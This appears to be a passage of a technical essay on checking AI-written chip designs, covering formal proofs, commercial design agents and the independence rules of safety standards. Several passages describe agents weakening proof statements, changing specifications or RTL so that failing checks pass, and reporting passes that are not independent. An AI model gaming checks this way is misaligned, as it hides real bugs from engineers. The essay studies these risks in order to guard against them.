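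Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *CircuitProver* that their agent completed all 63 proofs in a benchmark of arithmetic, control and memory circuits. A conventional program translates each design into Lean, so no language model can misread the RTL at that step. But the agent sees the design as well as the English text when it writes the formal specification, so it could copy errors from the design into the specification. Yang and colleagues test the specification exhaustively on small versions of the circuit. If these tests use the design as the reference, as their tests of the translation do, they can't expose an error copied from it.

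The perfect score also suggests that the benchmark measures skill at proving rather than at finding bugs. If one of the 63 designs had been wrong, the agent could have proved it correct only by writing a specification that allowed the error.

An agent can also make a failed proof succeed by changing the statement being proved. CircuitProver's agent may adjust its assumptions after a failure. In *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* (2026), a failed proof can lead to changes in the RTL, the specification and the properties together. This is useful if the specification was ambiguous. But unless somebody compares the result with the original requirements, all three can be consistent with each other and still differ from what the customer asked for.

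### Where Veri-Sure's properties come from

*VERI-SURE* (Liu, Zhou and Jiang, 2026) extends VerilogEval to 209 problems, 67 of which it classes as hard, and uses them to test a system that generates RTL and checks it formally. With GPT-5.2, the system solved 85.07 percent of the hard problems, compared with 73.13 percent when formal verification was removed. The difference of 11.9 points is eight problems, and some of it may be due to chance.

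"Formal verification" covers two agents here. One writes assertions, which run in an ordinary simulation. The other, which handles only logic without memory, writes a small reference model and has a solver compare it with the design. In a run over the whole benchmark, the system called this second agent 30 times, and four of those calls ended without a result. The study removed both agents at once, so most of the 11.9 points may have come from assertions in simulation rather than from proofs.

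Both agents take the required behaviour from a "design contract", a structured summary that another agent writes from the specification. The agent that writes the RTL uses the same contract, so a misreading in it can affect both the design and its formal checks.

Liu and colleagues measured how often this could happen by comparing all 209 contracts with their specifications by hand. Twelve contracts, or 5.7 percent, were wrong. Of their 13 errors, ten contradicted the specification and three added requirements that weren't in it. The system still solved nine of the 12 problems, because the repairs relied on simulations with the benchmark's trusted testbench. In a project without one, a design that followed any of the 12 contracts could pass its formal checks and still be wrong. Contract errors might also be more common in such a project, since the agent writing the contracts in this study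 could consult the trusted testbench.

The system uses the formal results only as hints for repair and accepts a design only if it passes the trusted testbench. The ablation is therefore evidence that formal checks help an agent find its mistakes, but it doesn't test whether those checks could replace an outside check.

The hints can expose a design error even when one model writes everything. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to design a circuit that multiplies two signed 8-bit numbers. The top bit of such a number counts as −128, but the design counted the second number's top bit as +128, so it would have computed 1 × (−128) as 128. The reference model had the sign right, and the solver found the difference. This was an error in implementing a clear requirement, like the unshared faults in Knight and Leveson's programs.

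Liu and colleagues' example of a useful assertion is less convincing. The assertion is meant to detect a register that updates on the wrong clock edge. It reports an error if the register's value differs between one falling edge and the next. But a register that correctly updates on rising edges will often change in between, so the assertion as printed would reject a correct design. The repair that followed changed only the output during reset, and the design then passed the trusted testbench. If the system had required the design to satisfy the assertion, it could have broken a working register.

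### Proving RTL against a C model

For circuits that mainly do arithmetic, chip companies often write a C or C++ program first, then prove that the RTL computes the same results. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied this practice to generated RTL in *FormalRTL*. Their reference models were 16-bit floating-point functions from SoftFloat, a public Berkeley library, and handwritten C code for HiFloat8, an 8-bit format used in Huawei's AI chips.

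The system splits the C program into functions and starts with those that don't depend on any others. For each function, GPT-5 writes an RTL module and a harness, the code that gives the C and the RTL the same inputs and requires the same outputs. An equivalence checker, hw-cbmc, then looks for an input for which their outputs differ. If it finds one, an agent uses it to repair the RTL, with a limit of 20 attempts. Li and colleagues ran this process 20 times for each module.

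| Module | Equivalent at first attempt | Equivalent after repairs | Lines of RTL, including submodules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit adder | 65% | 100% | 1,130 |
| Subtraction step within that adder | 5% | 95% | 700 |
| HiFloat8 multiplier | 95% | 100% | 684 |
| HiFloat8 adder | 70% | 100% | 818 |
| HiFloat8 adder using several clock cycles | 20% | 70% | 982 |

The success rate for each complete design assumes that its submodules are already correct. Li and colleagues multiply the rates of the parts to get the success rate of the whole design. The 16-bit adder's addition step succeeded 85 percent of the time and its subtraction step 95 percent, so the whole adder's rate is at most about 81 percent.

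The counterexamples account for much of this success. On one module that normalises numbers, 95 percent of runs succeeded when the agent was given counterexamples, compared with 55 percent when it wasn't. The solver's independence helps here because the solver finds rare inputs that an agent or engineer might not have tried.

However, the agent can see the C code when it writes the RTL, so the circuit isn't based on a separate reading of the specification. If the C code mishandles a case, the RTL has to mishandle it too, or the proof will fail. The proof therefore shows that the circuit is correct only if the C code is correct. SoftFloat is a good reference because it has had many users. The HiFloat8 code is newer, and Li and colleagues wrote both it and the accompanying specification, so fewer people have had a chance to find a mistake in it.

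C code also has no clock, so the tool in *Translation Validation of SystemVerilog-to-SystemC RTL Conversion by Reading the Generated C++* needs a number of cycles, L, and proves that the RTL's output equals the C++ function of the inputs L cycles earlier. In FormalRTL, the agent that writes the RTL also works out the number of cycles from the specification and puts it in the harness. If it misreads that number, the RTL and the harness will be wrong in the same way, as with the timer and its fifth clock edge. The harness can also hide errors if it assumes too much about the inputs. For example, a proof that excludes infinities would not show how the adder handles them. The cycle count and the assumptions take up only a few lines, so a person could check both in a few minutes.

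A project could instead have a language model write the reference model from the specification, as AutoVeriFix did in Python. Replacing AutoVeriFix's simulations with equivalence proofs would remove the false passes caused by untested inputs. But where the Python model is wrong, the RTL would pass only if it had the same error.

The calculation for the 100-clause specification assumed that the tests exercise every clause. An equivalence proof makes that assumption true for everything the reference model computes. But it doesn't change the number of shared misreadings, which is still 5 if both sides follow one reading and about 1.69 if two readers of the same kind work separately.

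### A formal specification that many people have tested

When a design follows a published standard, someone may already have written the statement to prove. Riscv-formal, an open-source framework from the developers of the Yosys synthesis tool, contains a small formal description of what each RISC-V instruction should do. To use it, a designer adds outputs to the processor that report each completed instruction, the registers it read and wrote, and the address of the next instruction. A solver then searches for any sequence of instructions, within a set number of clock cycles, in which a report contradicts the description.

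Other checks in the framework compare successive reports. One requires each instruction to start at the address that the previous report listed as next. This should expose an error like VerCore's missing flush without anyone choosing a program that triggers it. The designer still has to connect the extra outputs correctly. If an agent does this, a person should check that the reports come from the signals that update the registers.

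Sail is a language for describing instruction sets, and RISC-V International, the organisation behind the standard, has adopted a Sail model as its official formal specification. Engineers can translate the model into definitions for proof assistants. They can also run it as a simulator and compare its results with those of Spike and real processors. Each comparison checks one group's reading of the manual against another's, so a misreading is much less likely to survive than in a specification that one agent has just written.

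Alastair Reid's work at Arm showed that even a widely used specification can contain errors. Arm's manuals describe each instruction in pseudocode, written mainly for people to read. In *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* (2016), Reid described how he made this pseudocode executable and ran Arm's own processor tests on it. A failed test could mean that the specification was wrong. Reid and colleagues also translated the specification into Verilog and used it to check eight Arm processors with commercial property checkers.

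Tests couldn't find every error in the specification, so Reid wrote a second, shorter one. *Who Guards the Guards?* (2017) describes how he turned general rules about the v8-M architecture into formal properties that processor designers could review, then used a solver to check whether the detailed specification satisfied them. These checks led him to twelve errors, including two security bugs, in a specification that Arm had already tested extensively. Reid took care to keep the two specifications from sharing mistakes. A high-level rule about which code may enter a protected area is a different kind of text from the pseudocode for each instruction, so its author is less likely to repeat an error in that pseudocode.

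Reid's method would also work for a new block that has no public standard. If an agent writes a detailed reference model, an engineer can write a few general rules and prove that the reference model obeys them. The rules won't determine every output, but the proof will depend partly on the engineer's reading of the specification.

### Checking the statement

Before relying on a proof, an engineer should find out whether the statement could have failed. A vacuity check requires the tool to find at least one run in which the assertion's trigger occurs, which rules out passes like those Mali and Karfa found, where it never does. If the tool can't find such a run, the trigger may contain a mistake, or the assumptions about the inputs may rule it out. For example, a proof that every request gets a grant is meaningless if another line of the setup keeps the circuit in reset.

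A vacuity check doesn't catch an assertion that is true of any design. For example, a 4-bit counter can never exceed 15, because four bits can't hold a larger number, so an assertion that it doesn't will always pass. Seeding faults in the counter exposes the assertion, because none of them will make it fail. The same technique works on an equivalence harness. If the checker still reports a match after someone has deliberately broken the RTL, the harness's assumptions may exclude the inputs that would show the difference, or the harness may not compare the affected output.

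Neither technique detects a shared misreading. Suppose a counter should return to 0 after 9, but an agent misreads the specification as 10 and writes both the RTL and an assertion to match. The assertion isn't vacuous and would catch most seeded faults, but it would also fail on a seeded change that corrected the counter to return to 0 after 9.

That leaves human review of the statement, which is much less work than reviewing the design and its proof. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a project built around this idea. Over five weeks, Hickey directed a group of Claude agents that wrote a compiler, a small operating program and a chip with a RISC-V processor. He focused on the requirements, designs and statements, and reviewed none of the proofs, which Lean's kernel checked.

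For each proved statement, the agents also write a simplified version, and the kernel checks that the simplified version follows from the original. If it does, the simplified version can't lead a reader to think the agents proved more than they did. The reader may still approve a statement that is too weak or based on the wrong requirement. Hickey therefore has the requirements reviewed and settled in plain English before any work starts. He calls a specification a "description" if it is written after the code, because it may only record what the code does. His rules also forbid an agent working on a proof from weakening the statement to make the proof succeed.

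Hickey reports that no incorrect proof entered the record. The kernel guarantees this, but it does not check that the statement proved is the intended one. The project's list of errors caught during the mathematical work is more informative. Its numbering reached 256 in two weeks, and it includes claims with the wrong scope and mistakes in the statements themselves. Hickey specializes in formal methods and spent about 37 hours on the project during one period of almost five days. A design team without that experience may find a page of Lean as hard to review as the RTL.

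Such a team would find it easier to review a short list of properties in plain language, each next to its formal version and the specification sentence it comes from. Liu and colleagues' review of 209 contracts is evidence that people can find misreadings this way without running a simulation. The list may omit a requirement, so reviewers should also check the specification for sentences without a property.

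### How far the proofs reach

Zheng and colleagues list the explosive growth in the number of possible states among the main limits of formal methods. FormalRTL's largest design has about 1,130 lines and consists mostly of arithmetic. Li and colleagues left more complex control logic for later work, and the success rate for their HiFloat8 adder fell from 100 to 70 percent when the adder had to work over several cycles. The checker for translated designs does not accept circuits with more than one clock. Commercial tools can handle larger blocks, but engineers still have to split a big design into parts and state what to assume about each part's neighbours, which means interpreting the specification again for each assumption.

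Proof assistants avoid some of this growth because they don't have to search the states. *Rtl2lean* (2026) explains that a Lean proof can hold for arbitrary inputs and runs of any length. CircuitProver's proofs also cover every permitted bit width at once, whereas a property checker usually has to start again for each width. But somebody has to find the invariants, which used to require an expert. Language models are becoming useful for this work, and using them is safe because the kernel rejects any invariant that doesn't support the proof.

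Most projects still can't formally verify a complete chip. In the version of Hickey's chip for which he published a breakdown, 288 of the 902 storage bits came from designs that Lean had checked. Agents wrote the RTL for the other 614 directly. Lean also couldn't check whether the Verilog matched the verified designs or whether the synthesised gates matched the Verilog, so separate equivalence checkers handled those steps. Three agents built the checkers for the whole chain, and their results disagreed twice before the agents resolved the differences. Nobody had manufactured the chip when Hickey published his account.

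When a proof is impractical, engineers go back to comparing outputs on selected inputs. *Shift-Left High-Level Synthesis Verification via Knowledge-Augmented LLM Agent* (2026) compares C programs this way with versions rewritten for generating hardware. A tool called KLEE finds inputs that reach particular branches of the code, and the tests covered an average of 98 percent of the code across 107 pairs of programs. The paper describes the method as an approximation of a proof. The method first checks that both programs received the same inputs and attributes any mismatch to the testbench, so that a difference in the outputs points to the programs themselves.

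## Commercial design agents and the safety standards that require independence

Most chip projects get their simulators and provers from Cadence, Synopsys or Siemens EDA. In 2026 all three companies offered or demonstrated agents that operate these tools and write designs and tests for them to run. Chips for cars and aircraft have to meet safety standards that require some independence between the people who build a design and the people who check it.

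### Who does what

Cadence's ChipStack AI Super Agent combines separate agents for design, verification, integration and debugging, a Cadence executive told SiliconANGLE (2026). According to Cadence's *Reimagining Chip Design* (2026), the super agent splits an objective into tasks for these agents, which pass single steps to tool agents that run Cadence's simulators and provers. ChipStack writes or reworks both the RTL and the testbenches, working from the specification and any existing versions of either.

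In March, Synopsys (2026) announced a workflow in which agents write RTL from a specification, scan it for suspicious code, write a testbench for each unit and then rerun the verification tools until the design meets its targets. Synopsys' *Long-Horizon Domain-Specific Agents Across Silicon to Systems* assigns all of this to one product, the Verification AgentEngineer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, the product directs smaller task agents, and the simulators beneath them only run the tasks they are given.

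Siemens sells a set of five agents called the Questa One Agentic Toolkit. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* lists their jobs as writing RTL, scanning it, checking signals that cross between clocks, planning verification and debugging. None is listed as writing testbenches. Siemens' *Questa One Agentic Toolkit* describes a gateway that connects the agents to the simulators and other engines, and customers can choose their own language model.

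| Task | Cadence ChipStack | Synopsys AgentEngineer | Siemens Questa One toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the specification | Software that builds a "mental model" | Verification AgentEngineer | RTL Code Agent, from a description in plain language |
| Writing RTL | Design agent | Verification AgentEngineer | RTL Code Agent |
| Writing tests | Verification agent | Verification AgentEngineer | A planning agent, but no named testbench agent |
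| Running the engines | Tool agents | Task agents | Agents, through the gateway |
| Human role | Guides intent and supervises results | Approves at checkpoints | Keeps the authority to decide |

Separate agents don't necessarily have separate contexts. None of these documents specifies whether the agent that writes the tests can see the RTL or the designing agent's reasoning. In a July release, Synopsys (2026) says that its orchestrating agent derives the verification goals from the specification, the design, a repository of tests and the user's instructions. A goal derived from the design can inherit its errors, but tests from earlier projects may introduce an interpretation that the agent didn't produce.

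### One account of the design, used twice

Cadence explains more than the others about how its agents interpret a design. Before ChipStack writes anything, it builds a mental model, a graph of the design's parts, connections and intended behaviour. Freund (2026) describes the steps in *Cadence Brings Chip Verification to the Next Level with AI Agents*, a paper that Cadence sponsored. The software takes in the specification, RTL, behavioural models and a block diagram. It works out the hierarchy, connections and parameters, then reasons about how the parts relate.

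*Cadence Unwraps Agentic AI Super Agent for Chip Design and Verification* (Benson, 2026) quotes Kartik Hegde, who leads ChipStack at Cadence, calling the mental model the "source of truth" for agents that do design or verification. Cadence's *The Engineering Workforce Multiplier* (2026) confirms that the same mental model serves both jobs, and presents this as an advantage because it makes the RTL and the testbenches consistent.

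A shared mental model helps keep names and connections consistent between a design and its test. Kumar's generated testbench drove signals that belonged to the other side of a bus, and a shared mental model might well have prevented that. But it also means the test no longer relies on a separate interpretation of the expected behaviour. If the mental model wrongly records that the timer's interrupt rises at the fifth clock edge, the design and its test will both follow it, and the test will falsely pass.

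This is an inference from Cadence's description, since Cadence hasn't published an experiment on it. The verification agent may also go back to the original specification and could then notice the mistake. The nearest measured equivalent is Veri-Sure's contracts, which also stood between the specification and everything the agents wrote. Of those contracts, 5.7 percent were wrong.

Freund reports that "test correctness" reached about 83 percent with the mental model, compared with 42 percent for a system that looks up passages in documents. He doesn't explain how Cadence decided that a test was correct. If Cadence compared the tests with the mental model, a test that shared the model's misreading would count as correct.

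The mental model can also pass on errors from existing RTL. If a team gives ChipStack an old design and asks for a testbench, its behaviour may become part of the "truth" that the tests enforce. xpu.pub's *Cadence ChipStack AI Super Agent Cuts Design Time* (2026) notes that ChipStack's earlier software could take in RTL and specifications and write a fuller specification from them. Hickey would call the parts that come from the RTL a description, because they may only record what the code does. If the specification and the RTL disagreed, a tool that reported the conflict to an engineer would do the second reader's job, but silently choosing the RTL would hide the bug. Cadence's posts don't explain which source prevails.

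However, a shared model also makes a misreading easier to correct. An engineer who finds the fifth-edge entry can change it once, and the agents can regenerate both the timer and its test. Without a shared model, the same misreading might be hidden in a reference model, an assertion and several hundred lines of RTL.

### What the engines can judge

The vendors' best argument is that simulators and provers that engineers have relied on for years, not the language model, decide whether a proposed change passes. These tools contain no language model, so they don't share its tendencies, and a persuasive explanation can't make a failing run pass. Siemens' *Self-verifying, long-running EDA AI agents that engineers can trust* makes the strongest promise, that such tools will validate every decision before the next step begins. The arrangement also works with unreliable models, as long as the tools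 reject their bad proposals. People still make the important approvals.

The argument is right for a large class of errors. The engines catch code that doesn't compile, outputs that differ from the testbench's expected values, and RTL that violates an assertion, whether a person or a model wrote the code.

The argument works best for tasks like the one in Siemens' own example. An engineer tells the agent to characterise a library of standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which chips are built, and to fix any problems without asking because the engineer is going to bed. Characterisation means working out how fast each cell switches and how much power it uses at different voltages and temperatures. A circuit simulator can calculate this from the physics of the transistors, so nobody has to interpret a written description of what the customer wanted.

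"Ground truth" in Siemens' sense covers what a circuit does, but somebody still has to specify for the simulator or formal tool what the circuit should do. No physical law determines, for example, whether the timer's interrupt should come at the fourth edge or the fifth.

Agents also make decisions that no engine settles. When a test fails in Synopsys' flow, a root-cause agent reads the logs, groups the errors, forms a hypothesis and inspects the recorded signals to confirm it. The system then makes small changes to the RTL to prove that it has fixed the bug. This is a sensible test of the diagnosis if the RTL was wrong, but if the testbench was wrong, a change that makes the test pass puts a bug into a correct design.

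Sigasi's *The Hugging Face incident* criticizes this kind of decision. Sigasi, which sells software for checking hardware code, argues that a team has no real oversight if an AI proposes a change and only another AI judges it before it enters the project. It also argues that an agent's statement that the tests pass isn't an independent record of what happened. Sigasi worries about agents that quietly change the width of a bus while repairing a testbench, and about reviews that can't keep up with the amount of generated code.

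This objection applies to an agent that reviews RTL by reading it, decides whether the test or the design is at fault, or writes the account of the specification that everything else depends on. It applies much less to an agent that writes a test for a simulator to run, because the result doesn't depend on that agent's opinion of the code. Sion and April's same-model verifier helped in this way. A model's review can be useful even if it isn't enough to justify accepting a design.

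Sigasi's remedy is another deterministic tool. It builds a model of the whole project, including the dependencies between files, and shows an engineer the effects of each change before asking for approval. Sigasi claims that the tool can determine whether a change is correct, but also says that it doesn't replace simulation or formal verification. The second, narrower claim is the believable one, because both versions of the timer's comparison are valid Verilog with the same dependencies, and this kind of analysis can't show which one is correct.

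### What a person approves

All the vendors keep people involved, but in different roles. Verification Academy's *Human-Centered Agentic AI Workflows for RTL Verification*, which introduces the Siemens toolkit, describes agents that propose actions and carry out limited tasks while the engineer keeps the authority to decide. The overnight run gives the agent far more freedom. A June press release from Cadence, carried by I-Connect007, describes engineers as supervising outcomes and guiding intent.

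Synopsys has the most explicit plan. In *How AgentEngineer™ Technology Will Transform Engineering Workflows*, its chief executive, Ghazi (2025), expects people to specify requirements, then monitor the most autonomous agents at predefined checkpoints, and to shift from making decisions to validating them. Synopsys' *Teaching Agentic AI to Think Like an Engineer* recommends human review wherever mistakes could have serious consequences, and a record of every action the agent takes.

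According to Tom's Hardware, Synopsys expects teams to intervene less as they gain confidence in the agents. That is reasonable if their confidence comes from comparing the agents' work with something outside it, rather than from a long series of passing runs. Tom's Hardware also reports that no vendor has described when its agents stop retrying and call an engineer. If the timer's design and test conflict, the agent should call an engineer, because it lacks information about which edge the neighbouring block needs.

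What a person sees at a checkpoint matters as much as whether there is one. A report of passing tests shows an engineer that the design agrees with its checks. Freund, despite Cadence's sponsorship, warns that users still have to confirm that the RTL, assertions and tests match the specification's intended meaning. He also lists ambiguous and outdated specifications as limits on what an agent can safely automate.

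The invented 100-clause specification gives a rough idea of what an earlier approval could achieve. Suppose an agent misreads 5 clauses and writes its misreadings into a shared account of the design. If an engineer approves only the final test results, all 5 errors remain. An engineer who instead reviews the account clause by clause would miss about 1.69 of them on average if they find the same clauses difficult as the agent, or 0.25 if their errors are unrelated to the agent's.

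These figures assume that the engineer reads each clause of the specification before the agent's interpretation of it. An engineer who first reads a clear, confidently worded entry about the fifth edge may see nothing wrong with it when they then read the clause it interprets. Asking the designer what a paragraph means carries the same risk. As a precaution, the engineer could first write down the expected results for a few examples, such as the edge at which the interrupt rises when PERIOD is 4, and then compare them with the agent's.

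### Independence in three standards

DO-254 is the design-assurance standard for electronic hardware in aircraft. It grades hardware by the consequences of failure, with level A for the most serious. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart, EASA, recognise it in guidance documents (AC 20-152A and AMC 20-152A, respectively) as a way to show that hardware meets their rules.

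DO-254 requires engineers to verify every functional requirement and to do additional analysis for levels A and B, according to Butka's *Advanced Verification Methods for Safety-Critical Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2015). It describes what engineers must do but gives little guidance on how. The FAA sponsored Butka's research to inform its policy, but his recommendations aren't FAA policy.

At levels A and B, DO-254 also requires verification to be independent of the designer. A second engineer from the same department can provide this independence, as in ordinary industry practice.

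Butka recognises that following the requirements isn't enough if they are vague. He wants to keep verification separate from the writing of requirements and to eliminate human bias in how engineers interpret them. His main remedy is to generate random tests within the limits the requirements allow. This helps with shared omissions but doesn't remove bias from the expected results.

He also warns against making coverage the goal of verification, because engineers may then write tests that raise the coverage figure without checking the hardware any better. On one major microprocessor, he notes, code coverage led engineers directly to only 4 percent of the bugs they found, or 8 percent counting indirect effects. Synopsys' agent pursues coverage as a goal, so it carries the same risk.

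ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, defines more precise levels of independence for its "confirmation measures." These measures include reviews of important safety documents and an overall assessment of whether the product achieves functional safety.

| Level | Who carries out the confirmation measure |
|---|---|
| I0 | The measure is recommended; if it takes place, somebody other than the author must do it |
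| I1 | Somebody other than the author must do it |
| I2 | The reviewer must be outside the author's team and report to a different direct superior |
| I3 | The reviewer must be independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product |

At ASIL D, the standard's highest level of risk, the overall safety assessment requires I3. These rules protect reviewers from pressure by the people whose work they review. They apply to people in an organisation, so putting two agents in separate conversations doesn't satisfy them. A human reviewer in another department could satisfy I3, but might still miss the misreading of the timer if the review relied on the agents' reports. The levels also don't govern who writes each testbench, where a chip team would normally hope to catch that mistake.

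IEEE 1012, a general standard for verifying and validating systems, software and hardware, comes closest to addressing the problem of shared misreadings. It divides independence into three parts.

*Technical* independence means that the checkers took no part in development and that they form their own understanding of the problem and the proposed solution. They should also have their own analysis tools where practical. If they share a tool with the developers, they have to test it for faults that could hide errors in the product.

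*Managerial* independence means that a separate organisation is responsible for the checking and chooses what to examine, which methods to use and which problems to report. *Financial* independence means that the developers don't control the budget for checking, so they can't stop an inconvenient analysis by cutting its funding.

Applied to agents, technical independence would mean that a verifier could not rely on a mental model it shares with the design agent unless somebody had checked that model separately. A verifier with a fresh context forms its own interpretation, which meets part of the requirement. But if it runs on the same language model as the design agent, the two still share a tool that could hide errors. A verifier from another developer meets more of the requirement, to the extent that its mistakes differ from the design agent's.

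The other two parts also have equivalents in an agent system. If one orchestrator assigns both the design and the tests, and its goal is to finish the project, it can decide that a disagreement isn't worth pursuing. It may also use most of the shared computing budget on repairs, leaving little for testing. A team could give the verifier its own budget and let it report directly to an engineer rather than through the design agent. Disagreements would then be more likely to reach someone who could settle them, though the verifier could still misread the specification.

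### When a tool's output counts as checked

The standards also cover design tools. Qualifying a tool means collecting evidence that it works reliably for its intended use, which can take a lot of effort. DO-254 lets a project skip qualification if it independently assesses the tool's output. In a typical case, engineers don't have to prove that synthesis software never makes a mistake if they thoroughly test the hardware it produces.

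Under the FAA and EASA guidance, the assessment must also establish that the output is correct, and the project must justify how much of the output the assessment covers. A project that ran only one test on the timer would still have to qualify the tool that wrote it.

ISO 26262 reaches a similar result in two steps. The project team first considers whether a faulty tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product, or fail to detect one. If it could, the team judges how likely the project's other activities are to prevent or detect the tool's mistake. The tool needs no qualification if confidence in detection is high, but may need it if confidence is lower.

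An agent that writes RTL is a design tool under these rules because it can introduce an error. There is a good argument for using the exemption if engineers write the testbench from the specification or compare a processor with Spike, because the check then has a source outside the agent. The project must still justify the check's coverage and any part of it that depends on the agent's reading of the specification, such as timing.

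The argument gets weaker when the same language model writes the testbench. The simulator is independent of the model, but it assesses the RTL only against expected results that the model supplied. DO-254 dates from 2000, long before language models could write both files, so applying it here takes some interpretation. The sensible reading is that an assessment isn't independent if one mistake can make both the output and its assessment wrong. Under ISO 26262, the team would need high confidence that the model's tests detect the model's errors. Konstantinou and colleagues found that models in a fresh conversation detected only a quarter of their own hard-to-find Python faults, which gives no basis for that confidence.

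The testbench agent needs an assessment too, because a faulty testbench can fail to detect an error. A project might be tempted to use each agent's work to justify the other's:

1. The RTL agent needs no qualification, because the testbench checked its output.
2. The testbench agent needs no qualification, because its testbench works and accepts the RTL.

The two statements are circular together, though each can look reasonable in a separate document, and a timer that raises its interrupt at the fifth edge satisfies both. Putting the agents in separate conversations or using models from different developers reduces some shared errors but leaves the argument circular.

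To keep the verification from being circular, either the design or the testbench needs independent evidence that it is correct. Engineers could review the expected results against the specification, or compare the testbench with a reference that neither agent wrote. Seeded faults alone wouldn't be enough, because they don't reveal a misreading of the specification that both agents share.

A company could instead try to qualify the testbench agent. The company would need specifications with known correct interpretations, including awkward sentences like the one about the timer, and enough trials to measure how often the agent misread them. The results would apply only to the version of the system tested, on work similar to the trials. Siemens and Synopsys let customers choose the language model their agents use, and a customer who changed the model would have to show that the results still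 applied.
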